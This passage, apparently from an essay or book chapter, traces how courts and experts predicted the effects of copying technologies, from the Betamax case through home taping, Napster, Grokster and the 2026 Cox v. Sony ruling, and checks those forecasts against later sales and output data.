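The main scholarly contribution came from the law professor Wendy Gordon, whose article "Fair Use as Market Failure" appeared in the *Columbia Law Review* in 1982. Gordon started from the idea that copyright normally works through bargaining, with a user who wants a work paying the owner's price. She argued that judges should excuse a copier who did not pay only if three conditions held:

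1. Something prevented an ordinary bargain, such as the cost of negotiating.
2. Letting the copier have the use was good for society.
3. Excusing the copier would not substantially damage the owner's incentive to produce.

Home taping easily meets the first condition. Recording one episode might be worth a few cents to a viewer, and finding the copyright owner and agreeing on a price would cost far more. Home taping could stop meeting the condition if someone found a cheap way to collect the money.

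Gordon's test sets out what a judge should investigate. It does not predict how the VCR would affect Hollywood, so its accuracy as a forecast cannot be judged. The test implies that fair use should shrink as licensing gets easier, which is close to how the Texaco judges treated the Copyright Clearance Center in 1994. Its third condition still requires a forecast of harm, and Gordon's readers had the same thin evidence for that as everyone else.

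### Likely harm against possible harm

The Supreme Court heard the case in January 1983, heard it again in October, and ruled for Sony by five votes to four on 17 January 1984. The justices' papers, later made public, show that Harry Blackmun first drafted his opinion for a majority, which he lost after Sandra Day O'Connor raised doubts about the proof of harm.

Writing for the majority, Stevens borrowed a rule from patent law. Selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax met this test because sports leagues and other broadcasters did not object to home recording, and because time-shifting was fair use even when the copyright owner did object. Later courts narrowed the rule when they applied it to internet services.

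Stevens decided that time-shifting was fair by applying a rule for predicting harm. A copyright owner who challenges a non-commercial use must show that it is more probable than not that "some meaningful likelihood of future harm exists" if the use becomes widespread. The owner does not have to prove present harm, or that future harm is certain or even probable. Ferguson had found no meaningful likelihood of harm, so the studios lost. Stevens also said that courts could presume harm from commercial uses, but the Court cut back that presumption ten years later in the 2 Live Crew case.

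Blackmun thought this asked too much. He argued that evidence of probable harm may not exist yet when a new technology is spreading. If the copier adds nothing of their own, he wrote, the copyright owner should need to show only "a reasonable possibility" of harm. He understood Ferguson's reluctance to make predictions, but said it was a mistake to make the studios bear the risk.

The tests differ mainly in who bears the risk when a technology's effects are unknown. Under Stevens's rule the technology spreads, and a copyright owner whose fears were justified has to go back to Congress. This tests the prediction, but by the time the evidence arrives, millions of voters may own the machine, and a legislature will find it hard to charge them for using it. Under Blackmun's rule the owner can demand payment or a change in design before the harm appears. If the fear was mistaken, the public bears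 the burden of preventing harm that would never have happened, and it may be impossible to discover the mistake.

Blackmun wanted the trial court to find out how much recording infringed copyright, and instead of a ban he mentioned remedies such as a royalty, or a signal that would let broadcasters block recording of particular programmes. He also defined harm differently, as the studios' lost chance to charge people who recorded their programmes. People were paying for recorders and tapes so that they could watch at a convenient time, so he reasoned that most would pay the studios something too. On this view, even a net gain to the studios would not excuse the copying. The studios' later profits show that his list of possible losses was a poor forecast, but they do not refute his legal argument.

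The best prediction in the ruling is in a footnote about a memorandum that the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe wrote for the 1982 hearings. Tribe argued that home copying was commercial because a viewer with a homemade tape would not buy the studio's tape. Stevens replied that someone who watches a programme live is no more likely to buy the tape than someone who records it and watches it once. He added that no live viewer would buy a prerecorded tape without access to a machine to play it on. The VCR therefore also created demand for the studios' tapes, which Tribe's argument had left out.

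### What happened to films and television

Valenti's figure for VCR ownership was much too low. By 1990 about 57.7 million American households had a VCR, or 62.6 per cent of those with a television, according to Terra Media's *Predictions from 1982*. By 2001 the share was above 94 per cent, so the poorer households he worried about had bought them too. If VCRs had been as dangerous as he said, wider ownership should have made the damage worse.

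Cinema receipts in the United States and Canada rose from about $3.5 billion in 1982 to $5 billion in 1990, slightly faster than inflation. The number of tickets sold hardly changed, at just under 1.2 billion in both years. The average cost of making a major studio's film more than doubled over the same period, from about $12 million to about $27 million. Some of the increase went to stars' pay, but investment does not appear to have declined.

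Television advertising also grew, from about $15 billion in 1982 to more than $28 billion in 1990. The three big networks lost viewers, mostly to cable and independent stations. The economy was recovering from a recession, and nobody can say exactly what these figures would have been without the VCR. But Valenti had predicted devastation, and his forecast was wrong under any plausible estimate of those figures.

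The studios' prediction about advertisements was half right, since people did skip them. Digital recorders, which reached American shops in 1999, made skipping easier and removed most of the tedium on which Ferguson had relied. From 2007, networks and advertisers bought and sold advertising time using ratings that counted people who watched the advertisements within three days, including on a recorder. A 2010 study by the marketing researchers Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Carl Mela found that getting a digital recorder had no detectable effect on what households bought, partly because they still watched most television live. Advertisers did not stop paying, so Kummel was right about the sponsors, though too optimistic about the viewers.

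### The rental shops

The studios' largest gain came from tapes that people rented or bought. In 1977 Twentieth Century-Fox licensed fifty films to a small Michigan company, Magnetic Video, which sold them on cassette. Later that year George Atkinson began renting out tapes from a shop in Los Angeles, and thousands of others did the same. They did not need the studios' permission, because under the first sale doctrine someone who buys a lawful copy may resell it or lend it out.

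The studios disliked video rental because a shop could buy one tape and rent it out a hundred times. In the early 1980s Disney, Warner and Fox all tried leasing tapes to shops instead of selling them, and the shops resisted. The studios also asked Congress to change the first sale doctrine, with the Justice Department's support. In 1984 Congress gave record companies the right to forbid rental but refused film studios the same right.

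So the studios instead charged shops $60 to $90 for a new film, far more than a family would pay, and recovered some of the rental income in advance. This was the indirect appropriability that Liebowitz had described for library journals, and it worked well because almost everyone paying that price was a rental shop. Studios charged less for films they expected families to buy. Paramount sold *Top Gun* for $26.95 in 1987, with a Diet Pepsi advertisement at the start of the tape.

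Rental also dealt with the problem Gordon had identified, because nobody had to negotiate with viewers at home. The studio made one bargain with each shop, and the shop collected a dollar or two from each customer. By 1987 Americans were spending more on renting and buying tapes than on cinema tickets. In 2004 they spent more than $20 billion on tapes and discs, over twice what cinemas took.

Few of the people who testified or ruled had expected this. Valenti listed recorded cassettes among the markets the VCR would destroy. Ferguson came closest when he said the studios could sell cassettes themselves, but he saw them as competition for home recording and did not foresee the rental trade. He also expected much from the videodisc.

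Valenti next warned about copying from one VCR to another. The Los Angeles Times' *VCR Anti-Copying Device Urged* reported that in September 1986 he told the Senate this was "a deadly virus" and asked Congress to require a device in every recorder that would spoil the copies. The manufacturers replied that nobody would spend $6 to $8 on a rental and a blank tape to copy a film that cost a dollar to rent. They also said that VCRs would bring the film industry $1.8 billion that year. Congress did not require copy protection in VCRs until 1998, and the tape business grew throughout that time, so this forecast was wrong too.

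### Did the ruling cause the gain?

Commentators often credit the Supreme Court with the studios' success in home video. Liu (2005), in *Why Is Betamax an Anachronism in the Digital Age?*, wrote that the prosperous home entertainment market "later proved the wisdom" of the ruling. This gives the ruling too much credit, because the market was growing before it. Copyhype (2014), a blog sympathetic to copyright owners, notes in a review of James Lardner's history *Fast Forward* that all the studios were offering tapes by the early 1980s and that rental was booming. Manufacturers sold about four million VCRs in 1983, while the appeals court's ruling against Sony still stood.

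The right to rent out tapes came from the first sale doctrine, which the Sony ruling did not address. The studios' failure to get Congress to change that doctrine probably mattered as much to the rental shops as Sony's victory did.

On the other hand, the ruling protected the recording function, which helped sell VCRs. RCA launched a videodisc player in 1981 that was cheaper than a VCR but could not record, and abandoned it in April 1984 after losing hundreds of millions of dollars. If a court had ordered manufacturers to remove the recording function, fewer households would have owned a machine that could play rented films, at least for some years.

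A ban on video recorders was the least likely outcome, because the appeals court had suggested a royalty and Valenti was asking for one. A modest levy would have raised the price of the machines, but they were getting cheaper every year, and the levy would probably not have stopped the rental boom. The ruling therefore allowed the gains from home video and removed a risk to them, but the studios and rental shops produced those gains. Sony gained less than either, since its Betamax lost most of the market to the rival VHS format.

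### Home taping of music

Record companies had a better case against home copying than the film studios did. People listen to a favourite song hundreds of times, so most home tapers wanted to keep what they copied, and blank audio cassettes were cheap. Britain's record industry launched the slogan "Home Taping Is Killing Music" in 1981, and American record companies joined the studios in asking Congress for a levy.

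The officials who doubted the warnings about video accepted those about music. Rose told the subcommittee that the evidence supported a finding of significant harm. Shipments of records and recorded tapes fell from 726 million units in 1978 to 594 million in 1981, and their value fell from $4.1 billion to $3.6 billion. Sales of blank cassettes grew from 125 million in 1971 to 228 million in 1981. The two trends cover different periods, so they can't show that one caused the other. Wunder cited studies that estimated lost sales at $900 million a year or more. He acknowledged that rising prices, a changing population and video games had also hurt the industry, but reluctantly supported a levy on recording equipment and blank tapes.

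Congress did not pass a levy, so the warning that home taping was killing music can be checked against later sales. American record sales rose from $3.6 billion in 1982 to $7.5 billion in 1990. Recorded cassettes became the best-selling format, partly because of the Walkman, and then people bought their old albums again on compact disc. Taping may still have reduced the industry's sales, but it was not killing music. Other countries did impose levies, including West Germany, which had charged one on recorders since 1965 and extended it to blank tapes in 1985. The British government proposed a tape levy in 1986 and then dropped it.

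In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, published *Copyright and Home Copying*. A national survey that the Office had commissioned the year before found that about four in ten Americans over the age of ten had taped recorded music in the past year. They often copied recordings they already owned, for instance to play in the car. Tapers also bought more recorded music than other people. This contradicts the view that tapers had stopped buying music, though it does not prove that taping increased sales, since keen listeners probably do more of both. The Office's economists estimated that a ban on home taping would cost consumers more than it gained the record companies, at least in the short run.

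By then the industry was more worried about digital audio tape (DAT), which could make copies of copies without loss of quality. Sony and other manufacturers launched DAT recorders in Japan in 1987. American record companies threatened to sue anyone who imported them, and asked Congress to require a chip in the recorders that would block copying of specially treated discs. Government engineers tested the system in 1988 and found that it audibly damaged some music and was easy to defeat. Sony brought DAT to American shops in 1990. Within weeks the lyricist Sammy Cahn and several music publishers sued the company, and the two sides settled in 1991 by agreeing to support a new law.

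The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required digital audio recorders to include a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of those copies. Manufacturers and importers had to pay 2 per cent of the price of each recorder, within fixed limits, and 3 per cent of the price of blank digital media. Two-thirds of the money went to a fund for record companies and performers, and one-third to songwriters and music publishers. In return, nobody could sue consumers for non-commercial copying of music on these recorders or on ordinary cassette recorders.

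DAT sold mainly to recording studios, and Sony stopped making the machines in 2005. The recorders were expensive and few albums came out on DAT, so the three years of legal threats may not be the main reason consumers didn't buy them. Philips launched a rival digital cassette in 1992, with the new law in place, and gave up on it about four years later. The warning that DAT would flood the country with perfect copies cannot be tested, since so few people bought a recorder.

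The levy never raised more than a few million dollars a year. Its drafters had limited it to devices designed mainly to record music, which excluded the personal computers people were using to copy music by the end of the decade.

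## Napster, Grokster and file sharing

By the mid-1990s many people who wrote about the internet expected computers to end copyright. The lawyer Lance Rose disagreed in a 1995 *Wired* article, quoted in Elon University's database of early internet predictions. He pointed out that street markets had always sold bootleg tapes and that record labels had made their highest profits anyway. He argued that copyright only had to keep pirates out of the public marketplace. If an online pirate became visible enough to threaten real sales, the authorities would "bust it before it can make a dent" in the owner's profits.

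For a few years he seemed to be right, as American recorded music revenue rose from about $12 billion in 1994 to $14.6 billion in 1999. Napster opened in mid-1999. It operated openly and had nothing to sell.

### How Napster found a song

The MP3 format shrinks a recording to a fraction of its size on a compact disc, and by the late 1990s anyone could get software that copied a disc into MP3 files. Finding somebody who had the song you wanted was harder. Shawn Fanning, a college student whose roommate liked to swap music, solved this problem with a central index.

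1. A user installed Napster's free software and put the MP3 files she was willing to share in one folder.
2. When she logged on, her computer sent the names of those files, but not the files themselves, to Napster's servers. The servers added the names to an index of everything that people online were sharing.
3. Another user typed in a song or an artist. The servers searched the index and sent him a list of matching file names.
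4. When he chose one, the servers gave his computer the internet address of hers.
5. The two computers connected directly, and he downloaded the song from her hard drive.
6. When she logged off, her files disappeared from the index.

Users needed Napster's servers to find songs, though the music itself did not pass through them. By the summer of 2000 users were sharing about 10,000 files a second, and the company expected to have 75 million users by the end of the year. A statistician working for the record companies sampled 1,150 files and found that those companies or other copyright owners held the rights to 87 per cent of them.

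### The experts before Judge Patel

Eighteen record companies sued Napster on 6 December 1999, and songwriters and music publishers followed a month later. In the summer of 2000 they asked Marilyn Hall Patel, the chief federal trial judge in San Francisco, to stop the copying before trial. She had to predict the harm from a service about a year old, and both sides brought experts.

Deborah Jay surveyed college students who used Napster. She ran Field Research, the firm that had surveyed Betamax owners for the film studios in 1978. About 41 per cent of the students said or suggested that using Napster replaced CD purchases, and 21 per cent said it helped them decide what to buy. The more songs students had downloaded, the more likely they were to report buying less. Jay had studied only college students and declined to apply her results to other users.

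Michael Fine ran SoundScan, the company that counted record sales for the industry. He compared sales in the first quarters of 1997 to 2000 at shops within a mile of a college with national sales. National sales grew while sales near colleges fell, and they fell fastest near the forty colleges with the best internet connections and near colleges that had banned Napster. But the decline had begun in early 1999, before Napster existed, and Fine had left out CDs bought online. He also hadn't checked why the colleges had banned Napster. If they did so because students were using it constantly, the steeper decline there is evidence that Napster reduced sales, but if the bans worked, it is evidence against that.

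Peter Fader, a marketing professor at Wharton, told the court that Napster stimulated more CD sales than it displaced. His main evidence was an online survey in which about 28 per cent of Napster users said they now bought more music. Patel (2000), in *Memorandum and Order re Admissibility of Expert Reports*, reviewed each report and refused to rely on Fader's because he had barely supervised the survey, had never seen the letter inviting people to take part, and supplied almost no tables. She also found parts of Fine's study "troubling", but accepted it as support for Jay's.

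Napster also submitted a report by Lawrence Lessig, the only law professor among the experts Judge Patel discussed. He urged her to consider how an order would affect internet technology before issuing one. She excluded the report because lawyers may not testify about the law, and described it as legal opinion mixed with editorial comment.

In her main ruling in *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*, Patel (2000) found that Napster probably reduced CD sales to college students and that it made it harder for the record companies to start selling downloads. For the second finding she relied on the economist David Teece, who said that Napster had helped create an attitude that downloaded songs ought to be free. The companies had all made plans for paid downloads, and Universal and BMG meant to launch theirs that summer.

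Napster's economist, Robert Hall of Stanford, said that people would pay for music again if Napster lost at trial, but also that an order against Napster would destroy it because its users would move to similar services. Patel noticed that these claims conflicted, since users who went elsewhere for free music would not go back to buying CDs. She acknowledged that stopping Napster would not solve all the record companies' problems, but doubted that the order would destroy its user base. She thought that users who left for services such as Gnutella, a file-sharing network with no central index, would probably "switch back".

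### The appeal, and what became of the predictions

The Ninth Circuit suspended the trial judge's order against Napster two days after she announced it. In February 2001, in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*, the court upheld her findings on harm. It added that they did not depend on CD sales, because record companies were entitled to develop a new market even if Napster helped the existing one. This reasoning resembled the 1994 Texaco ruling on photocopying, which counted lost licence fees as harm.

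The judges disagreed with Patel about the Supreme Court's Sony rule, which protects equipment capable of substantial lawful uses. They said she should have considered Napster's potential uses as well as its current ones. Napster still lost because the record companies' trade association had told it about more than 12,000 infringing files and many of the songs remained available. The judges also thought Napster would probably lose on vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits from infringement it could police. The Sony rule does not limit that kind of liability.

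The appeals court also found Patel's order too broad, because it required Napster to keep infringing songs off its system by itself. She issued a narrower order in March 2001. According to Hits Daily Double's *Patel Gets Solomonic in Napster Decision*, the record companies had to supply titles, artists and file names, and Napster then had three business days to block each file. Napster (2001) reported to the court that the number of files listed per user had fallen by more than half in less than three weeks. Users got round the filter by misspelling names. In July Napster went offline to improve the filter, and Patel told it to stay offline until the filter caught everything. It never reopened as a free service, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

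Hall correctly predicted that users would move to similar services, but they did not come back as Patel had expected. The law professor Peter Yu wrote in *P2P and the Future of Private Copying* (2005) that the industry's tactics had driven copying underground and that people still traded billions of music files a month.

Teece's prediction about paid downloads was half right. Universal, Sony and their rivals opened two subscription services, Pressplay and MusicNet, in December 2001, five months after Napster closed. Each offered only part of the catalogue, subscribers could not move most songs to a portable player, and few people signed up. Hits Daily Double's *Patel Grants Napster* reported that Patel came to suspect that ventures backed by the record companies might be anti-competitive. Apple opened its iTunes store in April 2003 and sold a million songs at 99 cents each in the first week,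 although the same songs were free elsewhere. Downloads eventually brought in more than $2.5 billion a year in the United States. Free copying probably reduced that figure, but it did not prevent the market from forming, and the record companies' own services had done little to start it.

### Lunney and Ku on music without enforceable copyright

Some law professors accepted that copyright would become unenforceable against people at home and predicted that people would keep making music. Glynn Lunney of Tulane University expected networks without a central registry to replace Napster and individual lawsuits to become too expensive and politically unwise. In *The Death of Copyright*, Lunney (2001) argued that the lost revenue would have little effect on the supply of music, because people copy popular works most, and those works earn far more than it takes to get somebody to make them.

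Suppose a hit album and an obscure one each cost $300,000 to make, and the hit earns $5 million while the obscure album earns $310,000. If copying takes 30 per cent of the hit's revenue and 2 per cent of the obscure album's, the hit still makes a profit of $3.2 million and the obscure one just covers its costs. Both albums get made, and the public keeps money that wasn't needed to get the hit made. If copying takes 30 per cent from both, the obscure album would lose money, so nobody makes it.

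Lunney's argument therefore depends on copying being concentrated on hits. It also treats the profit on a hit as surplus, which record companies disputed. Patel recorded that as few as 10 or 15 per cent of albums were hits and that the companies relied on these for their profits. A company that can't tell in advance which albums will succeed uses the profit from its hits to pay for the others, so copying that hurts only hits could still reduce the number of new albums.

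Raymond Ku's central claim, in "The Creative Destruction of Copyright" (*University of Chicago Law Review*, 2002), was that copyright existed mainly to pay for making and shipping copies. Listeners now paid for that themselves when they bought computers, blank discs and internet connections, so he argued that the public no longer needed to give publishers exclusive rights. He expected musicians to keep working, since most earned little from record royalties and lived on concerts and other income, which he suggested supplementing with a levy. He gave less weight to record companies' other costs, such as studio time, advances and promotion.

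Lunney also made a political forecast. He thought copyright owners got their way in Congress partly because they could portray copiers as a few dangerous pirates, and that they would lose this advantage once they had to sue ordinary citizens. From 2003 to 2008 the record companies sued or settled with about 35,000 people, including a twelve-year-old girl in New York. A jury ordered a Minnesota woman, Jammie Thomas, to pay $222,000 for 24 songs. In December 2008 the industry announced that it would stop bringing such cases, so Lunney was right about the lawsuits.

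He was partly right about the politics. Congress strengthened copyright enforcement in 2008, when the lawsuits were at their height, but it dropped the Stop Online Piracy Act in 2012 after millions protested. Jessica Litman, another law professor, had hoped in her 2001 book *Digital Copyright* that the public would become a force in copyright politics. A reviewer on FindLaw thought the end of Napster had already proved her too optimistic, but the 2012 protests suggest that this judgment was premature.

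### What happened to record sales

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade association, publishes estimates of what Americans spend on recorded music, including downloads and subscriptions. The table converts these estimates to 2014 prices using the consumer price index.

| Year | Revenue in billions of dollars | In 2014 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 14.6 | 20.7 |
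| 2001 | 13.7 | 18.4 |
| 2003 | 11.9 | 15.2 |
| 2005 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
| 2008 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| 2010 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Adjusted for inflation, the record industry's revenue fell by about two-thirds in fifteen years. File sharing was not the only possible cause. People replacing their old records with CDs had boosted sales for a decade, but many had finished by 1999. DVDs and video games competed for the same money. After 2003 a customer who wanted one song could buy it for 99 cents instead of paying $15 for the album. Economists therefore tried to measure the effect of file sharing separately.

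The study that record companies most disliked was by Felix Oberholzer-Gee of Harvard and Koleman Strumpf of the University of Kansas, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2007. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf matched downloads from two file-sharing servers during the last seventeen weeks of 2002 with weekly American sales of 680 albums. People both buy and download popular albums, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers needed something that affected Americans' downloading but not their demand for the music, and they chose German school holidays. About one in six American downloads came from Germany, and German teenagers at home kept their computers connected, which gave Americans more files to download. The estimated effect of downloads on sales was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

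The economist Stan Liebowitz, who had worked out how publishers could profit from photocopying, attacked this result for years. He argued that German students supplied too few of the files to affect American downloading noticeably, since Americans could get the same songs elsewhere. The study period also ended with the Christmas shopping season, when sales rise for other reasons. The two economists defended their method in a later article, but they did not release their download data, so nobody else could repeat the analysis. That is a serious problem for such a widely quoted result, and the method based on German school holidays does look weak.

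Early in 2002 Liebowitz doubted that downloading was doing much damage, but later figures persuaded him that it was. In a 2008 study he compared record sales in 99 American cities between 1998 and 2003, found that sales fell more where more people had internet access, and concluded that file sharing had caused the entire decline. His method has a weakness too, because internet access could also have reduced record sales by giving people other ways to spend their evenings, though he tried to allow for this.

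Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel of the University of Pennsylvania asked several hundred college students which albums they had bought and downloaded and what each was worth to them. In their 2006 article they estimated that each downloaded album replaced about a fifth of a purchase, and possibly much more. For hit albums released between 1999 and 2003, downloading cut average spending per student from $126 to $100. It also made the average student better off by about $70, mainly because students downloaded many albums they would never have bought at full price. These results support Jay's finding on substitution, but they contradict the suggestion, sometimes made by record companies, that every download was a lost sale.

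In a 2006 study, Alejandro Zentner used a 2001 survey of about 15,000 Europeans to estimate that file sharing made a person about 30 per cent less likely to buy music, and that sales in 2002 would have been nearly 8 per cent higher without it.

Most later studies found that file sharing reduced sales. In 2017 Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang reviewed the research on music and film and counted 25 peer-reviewed articles, 22 of which found that piracy hurt sales. Their research group at Carnegie Mellon University received money from the Motion Picture Association of America, but other economists' surveys had reached similar conclusions. The size of the effect remains in dispute. Liebowitz concluded from the literature in 2016 that the typical estimate attributed the whole decline in sales to file sharing. That is hard to accept for the years after 2003, when people were buying single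 songs instead of albums.

The record companies were therefore right about the direction of the effect on sales, and their forecast was more accurate than their warnings about cassettes. Fader and Rose were wrong, although the courts did shut Napster down, as Rose expected. The shutdown came nineteen months after the first lawsuit, when users already had alternatives.

### Fewer songs, or worse ones?

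Record companies' lost revenue becomes a problem for listeners if musicians make less music or worse music as a result. Lars Ulrich, the drummer of Metallica, which had sued Napster, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2000 that if music was free to download, the industry would not be viable and the diverse voices of its artists would disappear. Ulrich had an obvious interest, but his prediction follows from the usual justification for copyright.

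The number of new albums released in the United States rose from about 35,500 in 2000 to nearly 80,000 in 2007. But most of them sold very few copies, so the increase is weak evidence of whether listeners were better off.

Waldfogel therefore tried to measure quality in a 2012 study in the *Journal of Law and Economics*. He combined 88 critics' lists of the best albums of a decade or of all time into an index of how much acclaimed music came out each year. He also used data on sales and radio play. People normally listen to a song less as it ages, so he first estimated the effect of age. If songs from 2005 are played more than songs from 1995 were at the same age, the 2005 songs are probably better by listeners' standards. The critics' index did not fall after Napster, and the two measures based on sales and airplay suggested that quality had risen substantially since 1999.

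He credited cheaper technology, which let musicians record on a home computer, distribute files for almost nothing and find listeners online. Independent labels released about one in eight of the albums on the *Billboard* 200 sales chart in 2001 and about one in three in 2010. Napster had predicted in a 1999 planning document that it could promote and distribute new artists "at a fraction of the cost". New artists did get cheap distribution, but mostly from other companies.

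This evidence shows that Ulrich's forecast was wrong, but not that copying was harmless to supply. Without file sharing, the same fall in costs might have produced even more good music. Waldfogel and Telang found that copying harmed supply in India, where pirated videocassettes and cable television spread between 1985 and 2000. Film revenue fell but costs did not, and producers made fewer films, which audiences rated lower.

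In *Copyright's Excess* (2018), Lunney, like Jaszi, checked his own prediction. He compared American record revenue with the output of hit songs from 1961 to 2015. In his data, years with higher revenue had fewer and worse hits. He attributed this to extra revenue going mostly to stars, who can then afford to work less. This claim is bolder than the one he made in 2001, and the evidence for it is weaker because it comes from one country over a period in which musical fashion, recording technology and the method of compiling the *Billboard* charts all changed.

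Lunney's original forecast has held up better, since there was no visible shortage of music after revenue fell by two-thirds. But studies disagree about his reason for it. David Blackburn found in 2004 that file sharing cost well-known artists sales and helped unknown ones, as Lunney's argument requires. Robert Hammond, who studied albums that leaked before their release date, found in 2014 that sharing helped mainstream albums and did little for niche ones. Lunney's critics were right that record companies would have less to spend on risky albums, but musicians also needed less of the companies' money.

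Ku's forecast that musicians would earn a living in other ways was half right. Concert ticket sales in North America rose from about $1.5 billion in 1999 to $4.6 billion in 2009. Julie Mortimer, Chris Nosko and Alan Sorensen found in 2012 that file sharing reduced album sales but raised concert income for smaller artists, probably because more people heard of them. However, the economist Alan Krueger estimated that the top 1 per cent of performers took 56 per cent of concert revenue in 2003, up from 26 per cent in 1982. Ku's larger claim, that digital music does not need copyright, cannot be tested, because businesses such as Apple still had to buy licences even when their customers could ignore the law.

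### Grokster's network and Souter's rule

The services that replaced Napster were shaped by its defeat in court. Grokster gave away software for FastTrack, a network it shared with the larger service Kazaa. FastTrack automatically chose users' computers with fast connections as "supernodes", which temporarily indexed the files on the computers around them. A search went to one supernode, which passed it on to others, and the download then ran directly between two users. A rival company, StreamCast, distributed a program called Morpheus that later used Gnutella, where requests passed from one user's computer to the next. Neither company ran an index of its own, so if both had closed, their users could have gone on sharing files.

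Film studios, record companies and music publishers sued both companies in 2001. Their expert estimated that nearly 90 per cent of the files available on FastTrack were copyrighted works. The trial judge ruled for the companies in 2003 and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2004. The software had lawful uses, so the Sony rule protected it unless the companies knew of particular infringements while they could still prevent them. The companies had no index of files, so they could not prevent the infringements they learned about.

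The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this ruling in *MGM v. Grokster* on 27 June 2005. Justice David Souter wrote that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable when users infringe. The distributor must take some active step, such as advertising an infringing use. Souter found three kinds of evidence of this intent.

- Both companies had gone after former Napster users. StreamCast had drafted an advertisement that asked, "When the lights went off at Napster . . . where did the users go?"
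- Neither had tried to develop a filter.
- Both sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more.

Souter added that the last two would not be enough without other evidence of intent.

The inducement rule in Grokster did not require the justices to predict the effects of file sharing. A judge applying the rule reads the company's emails and advertisements, and need not predict how a technology will affect music sales or how people will use it in ten years. The Court did not decide whether Grokster would have won if its executives had left less evidence of their intent.

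### Ginsburg and Breyer on lawful uses

Two groups of three justices disagreed about the question the Court had left open. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, with Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Kennedy, thought the companies might be liable even without evidence of inducement. The evidence of lawful use was largely anecdotal, and users were infringing copyright on an enormous scale. She saw too little proof of a "reasonable prospect" that substantial lawful uses would develop over time.

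Justice Stephen Breyer, who had questioned the case for copyright as a young professor in 1970, wrote for himself, Stevens and O'Connor. He noted that about 10 per cent of the files on the network seemed to be lawful, close to the roughly 9 per cent of recording that was authorised in *Sony*. He expected lawful uses to grow as more people put free material online. He predicted that a stricter test would discourage inventors, who could not know in advance how customers would use a product and risked damages of up to $30,000 for each work infringed. He thought that any decline in creative production was probably not substantial, and that copyright owners could sue individual infringers and sell music through lawful services.

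Breyer's forecast about production fits Waldfogel's later evidence. He was right that engineers could put peer-to-peer technology to lawful uses. Kazaa's founders used the same approach for Skype, which let people make free telephone calls over the internet and had many millions of users by the end of 2005. Software companies distributed large programs through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol introduced in 2001. But Ginsburg was right about the product before the Court, because Grokster's own program never acquired a large lawful following.

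### The networks and the investors

Grokster closed in November 2005 and agreed to pay $50 million. A judge found StreamCast liable the following year. LimeWire, which became the most popular program in the United States, lost in court in 2010 and settled for $105 million. Souter's rule was effective against companies that left a record of their intentions, but for years it had little effect on the networks. The research company BigChampagne counted about nine million people on them at a typical moment in 2005, roughly twice as many as when the record companies started suing users in 2003. The number of Americans downloading from such networks fell in the following decade, as lawful services improved and LimeWire closed.

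The Court left the Sony rule as it was, so nobody could observe the effects of the stricter test that Breyer warned about. The nearest evidence concerns Napster. Rutgers law professor Michael Carrier interviewed 31 people from technology companies, record labels and venture capital firms for "Copyright and Innovation: The Untold Story" (*Wisconsin Law Review*, 2012). Many said that investment in digital music dried up after the Napster ruling. Founders described abandoning projects, or spending their money on lawyers and large advance payments to record companies.

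Investors had reason to be alarmed. The venture capital firm Hummer Winblad had paid $13 million for a fifth of Napster in May 2000, while Napster was being sued. In 2003 Universal and EMI sued Hummer Winblad, arguing that it had helped Napster's users infringe. Investors normally expect to lose no more than they put in, and a claim for damages on thousands of songs could cost far more.

Carrier's interviews are good evidence of how investors and founders understood the risk, but weaker evidence of how much innovation the ruling prevented. His witnesses were recalling events from about ten years earlier, and some were explaining why their companies had failed. Internet shares also began to collapse in March 2000, and investors abandoned online pet shops and grocers that had no copyright problem, so some of the lost investment would have disappeared even without the ruling.

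Investment in copying technology didn't stop. Google bought the video site YouTube for $1.65 billion in 2006, when it was already hosting many unauthorised clips, and held back one-eighth of the shares for a year as security, partly against legal claims. A company of Google's size could treat the legal risk as part of the price, but the small firms Carrier studied could not, so Breyer's prediction looks more accurate for start-ups than for large companies.

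### *Cox v. Sony* and the internet provider

After suing Napster, then software companies, then individual users, the record companies turned to internet providers. They sued Cox, a large cable company, over infringement by its subscribers in 2013 and 2014. Cox had responded to a monitoring firm's notices with warnings and some suspensions, but over about two years it disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

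A jury in Virginia decided in 2019 that Cox had wilfully contributed to the copying of more than 10,000 works. Stohr reports in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* that the jury awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 a work. A federal appeals court threw out the damages and part of the verdict, but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to infringement by serving customers it knew were infringing.

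The Supreme Court reversed that finding in March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that liability requires intent, which can be proved only by showing that a company induced infringement or provided a service tailored to it. The inducement test came from Souter's opinion in *Grokster*. According to Morgan Lewis, Thomas took the meaning of "tailored" from Ginsburg's concurrence in the same case, which described a product with no substantial lawful use. Ginsburg wrote the concurrence to hold more companies liable, but in 2026 her definition helped clear a company of liability because an ordinary internet connection obviously has lawful uses.

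Under the ruling, Napster would no longer be liable merely for knowing about specific infringing files and failing to remove them, which was one ground on which it lost its appeal. The ruling does not change vicarious liability, so Napster could still lose for profiting from copying that it had the power to police. It would probably be liable for inducement too, because its co-founder Sean Parker had written that it was "not just making pirated music available but also pushing demand". An operator with an index like Napster's whose executives had not encouraged infringement might defeat the inducement claim, but would still face the vicarious liability claim.

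Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She would have kept other grounds for liability, based on the general law about aiding wrongdoing. AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, notes in *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) that it had argued for a similar position.

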